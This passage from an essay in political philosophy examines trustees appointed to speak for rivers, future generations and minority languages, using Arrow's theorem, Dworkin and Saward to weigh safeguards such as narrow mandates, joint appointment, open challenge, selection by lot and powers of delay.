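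A trustee with enough weight can cause a ranking to be either imposed or dictated. In the simplified valley of 100 people, where nobody gains or loses more than 1 unit by moving from one option to another, a trustee who scores one option 1 and the other 0 always decides how the two are ranked if the trustee's weight is above 100. If the mandate fixes those scores, the ranking is imposed, whoever holds the office. If the trustee can choose the scores freely, the trustee dictates the choice between those two options. Dictating a full ranking of three options with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 takes a weight above 200, because neighbouring options differ by only half a point.

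A veto is weaker than dictatorship, because a trustee with a veto can block a dam in the valley but cannot build one that the others reject. However, if the mandate requires the trustee to veto every dam, "no dam" is imposed. A trustee who can only delay a decision can impose a result temporarily, and one who can only give advice cannot impose a result at all.

No trustee in the table is close to being a dictator. The ban on mining in Los Cedros comes closest to an imposed ranking, because the people who live around the forest could not bring the mine back even if they all agreed to. Arrow could accept a few imposed choices, because his theorem, that no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, requires only three options that nobody has ranked in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists a weak form of the Pareto principle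 among the conditions, and an imposed ranking violates it if everyone prefers the forbidden option.

Arrow linked the extreme case, a rule that gives the same ranking whatever anybody wants, to the Platonic belief in a social good that exists regardless of what people want. He noted that elites had used this belief to justify their rule, though he did not think it had to be used that way. A trustee for a holistic good relies on a limited form of the same belief. If the river's intactness matters whether or not anyone cares about it, it must sometimes outweigh a small benefit that every living person wants. Any safeguard that always prevented this would also stop the river from counting separately in the sum.

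### Leaving a good out also favours someone

A planner who refuses to appoint a trustee still takes a side, because the residents' sum then gives the river a weight of zero, which suits people who want cheap electricity. Arrow held that deciding which preferences should count is itself a value judgement. He could find no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and the same man's extreme distaste for the existence of "heathenism" in Central Africa. Most people would count only the first, but they need a moral reason to do so. Arrow also observed that a free market does not directly count the pleasure people take in a neighbour's lawn.

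The same reply applies to elections, which leave out people not yet born. FDSD's *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations* (2015) starts from the common complaint that democracies favour the short term.

This reply works against anyone who demands a neutral scheme, because no scheme is neutral, but it doesn't show that a particular trustee is right. A weight of 15 is as much a value judgement as a weight of zero, and zero has a practical advantage because no official can adjust it to please a friend. The argument is more convincing for the Whanganui, where the Crown had already imposed its own idea of a river, than for a place where nobody had imposed one.

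### Dworkin's rich cultural structure

In the essay *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked for a way to protect a culture without ranking its members' ways of life. He distinguished particular works, such as an opera, from the structure that makes them possible, including a shared language and artistic traditions. He argued that a government should not subsidise opera on the grounds that opera lovers lead better lives, but that it may protect a rich structure that offers many different possibilities of value. He described the living as trustees of that structure for the people who will inherit it.

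This argument would help a trustee for the fishing community's language. The trustee would only have to claim that children in a valley with two languages have more possibilities than children in a valley with one, not that the language's speakers live better than their neighbours. Taxpayers who never use the language might still ask why they should pay for it. Dworkin answered this objection for high culture by arguing that popular culture borrows from it, so people who never go to the opera benefit too. The neighbours may borrow songs and place names from the small language, but probably not enough to justify a large bill.

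Deciding what counts as rich is a harder problem. Suppose the language dies, but the dam's profits pay for a theatre, a music school and a sailing club. The valley may then offer more possibilities than before. A trustee who replies that a language is worth more than a sailing club is probably right, but is now ranking ways of life. Dworkin's argument supports variety, but a trustee for one language needs a reason to save that language in particular.

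### Testing claims by challenging them

In *The Representative Claim* (2006), the political theorist Michael Saward accepts that representatives partly invent the people they represent. He divides a claim to represent someone into five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of some real thing, the referent. In the Welsh annual report, the commissioner's office is the maker, the commissioner is the subject, and the grateful child is the object. The referent is everyone who will actually be ten in 2050, and the audience is whoever reads the report.

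The audience can always dispute how a claim portrays them and ask what right its maker has to say what they want. Saward warns that a claim can also silence people by speaking in their place, but adds that it may give them an identity they can use to object.

Nature cannot object to how people describe it, so Saward wants them to offer competing descriptions. He criticises Goodin for writing as if observers could simply discover nature's interests, when they always supply some of those interests themselves. When a government planned to dam Tasmania's Franklin River in the early 1980s, the state's premier called it a "brown, leech-ridden ditch", while environmentalists described it as a wild river. Neither description was neutral, but the public could compare them.

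For human constituencies, Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, proposes a stricter test, under which a claim to represent a constituency is democratically legitimate to the extent that the right constituency accepts it, without coercion and where others are free to contest it. In *Making Representations*, Saward insists that this judgement belongs to the constituents and not to political theorists. The test can be applied to Te Mātāwai, because Māori speakers can reject its account of what their language needs, but not to a commissioner for the unborn, whose constituents cannot yet accept or reject anything.

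Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, ask whom future people would accept as representatives if they could choose. They compare such a representative to a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient and has to consider what the patient would have wanted. Almost anyone could claim that future people would approve of them, so Byskov and Hyams look for representatives with experience of climate harm and a motive to help. They conclude that communities already suffering from climate change are the best candidates.

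Appointing people who have lost a house to a flood as trustees gives another group a special voice. They know something that a minister may not, but they can't learn from a flood whether people in 2150 would rather have a river or a reservoir. A relative who decides for a patient can also draw on years of conversation with the patient, which no trustee has had with people not yet born.

### A narrow mandate with broad support

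A narrow mandate gives a trustee's own opinions less influence. If the valley's law told the trustee to keep the native fish at their present numbers, the angler and the biologist would have to do much the same job. If the mandate is also adopted by a broad vote, no single faction has chosen the goal. In 2007, for example, Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously to create a commissioner responsible for the right to a healthy environment.

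In Arrow's terms, a narrow mandate gives the trustee less chance to dictate by imposing more in advance. This is an improvement if the people who adopt the mandate disagree about most other things, since it can leave out each group's pet causes. But the people who adopt it are all alive, and a mandate that suits every living group may require very little of any of them.

A mandate that most people can agree on also tends to be vague. Almost anyone can support the Whanganui's four values or "the long-term benefit of humanity", so whoever interprets them regains the power that the mandate was supposed to limit. If the wording is precise, the trustee may have to ignore a serious harm that nobody listed. A trustee for native fish could do nothing about silt until it began to kill the fish. But specific wording can also help a trustee. Hungary's constitution later named forests, native species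 and cultural assets, which gave the deputy commissioner useful arguments that Fülöp's mandate had not provided.

### Appointment by opposed parties

Joint appointment addresses the complaint that Dobson's proposal lets one group choose the representatives. The Crown and the iwi must agree on both people who speak for the Whanganui River, so neither side can appoint an activist the other considers hostile. But this protects only the groups that take part in the appointment. The farmers along the river don't choose its guardians, and people who live from illegal mining have no guardian on the Atrato. The need for agreement can also disappear, as it did in Hungary when one party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

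The cost is that fewer people are acceptable. Suppose that each party would accept 60% of the qualified candidates and that the parties judge independently. Two parties would both accept

$$0.6^2 = 36\%$$

of the candidates, but five would all accept only $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$. Hungary's parties rejected three candidates before they agreed on Fülöp. The few who survive such a process may be unusually fair, or may simply never have said anything controversial about rivers.

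Joint control can keep causing problems after the appointment, because either of the Whanganui River's guardians can block a lawsuit. This protects both sides from a partisan guardian, but it sometimes harms the river.

### Open challenge

When the represented party can't correct a trustee, the best available substitute is to let other people challenge the trustee. A rival can show that the trout an angler favors are eating a river's native fish, or that a biologist has miscounted the fish. Such challenges cannot settle whether the river should have trout at all, so a judge who has to decide that may rely on personal taste.

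People who think the trustee is asking for too much must also have the right to challenge it. Spain lets anyone sue in the Mar Menor's name, which helps a resident who wants stricter limits on fertiliser but not a farmer who wants looser ones, because the farmer can hardly claim to be suing for the lagoon. In Nagarhole, a rule that let anybody sue for the tigers would not have helped the 6,000 people facing eviction unless they could also contest the case for moving them.

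Letting anyone challenge a trustee slows its work and makes its agreements less secure. India's Supreme Court feared that a deity would be at the mercy of everyone who claimed to be its friend. Challengers with more money and education will also get more attention, a problem Saward acknowledges with unelected spokespeople in general.

Saward warns that if a government tries to solve this by giving the best critics official seats, those critics can lose touch with the people who made them worth hearing. He cites Sarah Maddison's account of Australia's elected national bodies for Aboriginal people, which failed partly because the government had created and funded them. Some critics are therefore more useful outside the office, even if they are unpaid.

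### Selection by lot

If the valley drew its trustees at random, no party or campaign group could fill the office with its supporters. Byskov and Hyams mention a randomly selected second chamber among existing proposals, and Thompson preferred an assembly of ordinary citizens to a commission of experts. But a lottery does not give the people it selects authority from those they speak for. O'Neill asks whom a retired manual worker on a citizens' jury about a wet fen is supposed to represent. The worker has no mandate from other retired workers or from the fen.

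A lottery also replaces a faction's taste with that of the general public, which may be just what the trustee was meant to question. In the original valley of 10,000 households, nine in ten gain from the dam. If that valley chose a jury of 12 from different households at random, the chance that none of them would come from a household that loses its land is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

More than a quarter of such juries would therefore contain nobody from the flooded land, and hardly any would have a majority from it. Reserving seats for those households would help, but somebody would then have to decide which groups deserve them.

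The members would need time and expert help to learn about silt and fish, and whoever chooses the experts could influence the members. It also has to be hard for people drawn in the lottery to refuse, or the members will largely select themselves, as the volunteers in Yahaba did.

### Delay and reasons

Limiting a trustee to delaying decisions or demanding reasons for them addresses the worry about imposition better than the other safeguards do, because the trustee cannot permanently overrule anyone. A majority that wants a dam, for example, can still build it. Ekeli's version also avoids favouring one group, since any third of the legislators could use these powers.

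Having to give reasons in public can restrain the trustee as well as the government. O'Neill's notes connect this with Kant's idea that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not publicly admit the principle behind it. An angler who wants trout for private enjoyment would struggle to defend this publicly as the river's interest. The test exposes selfishness more easily than sincere bias, and the biologist's dislike of introduced fish would pass it.

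How much a trustee can impose through delay depends on the timetable. When the Knesset faced a deadline, Shoham's requests for more time could work almost like a veto, so a power that looks modest can still impose a result. Without a deadline, a determined government can wait, or publish a weak explanation and carry on. Delay also does nothing about existing harm, such as an old dam that is already killing fish. Advice is the power least likely to impose the trustee's taste on people who don't share it, but it is also the easiest to ignore, as Walker found with data centres.
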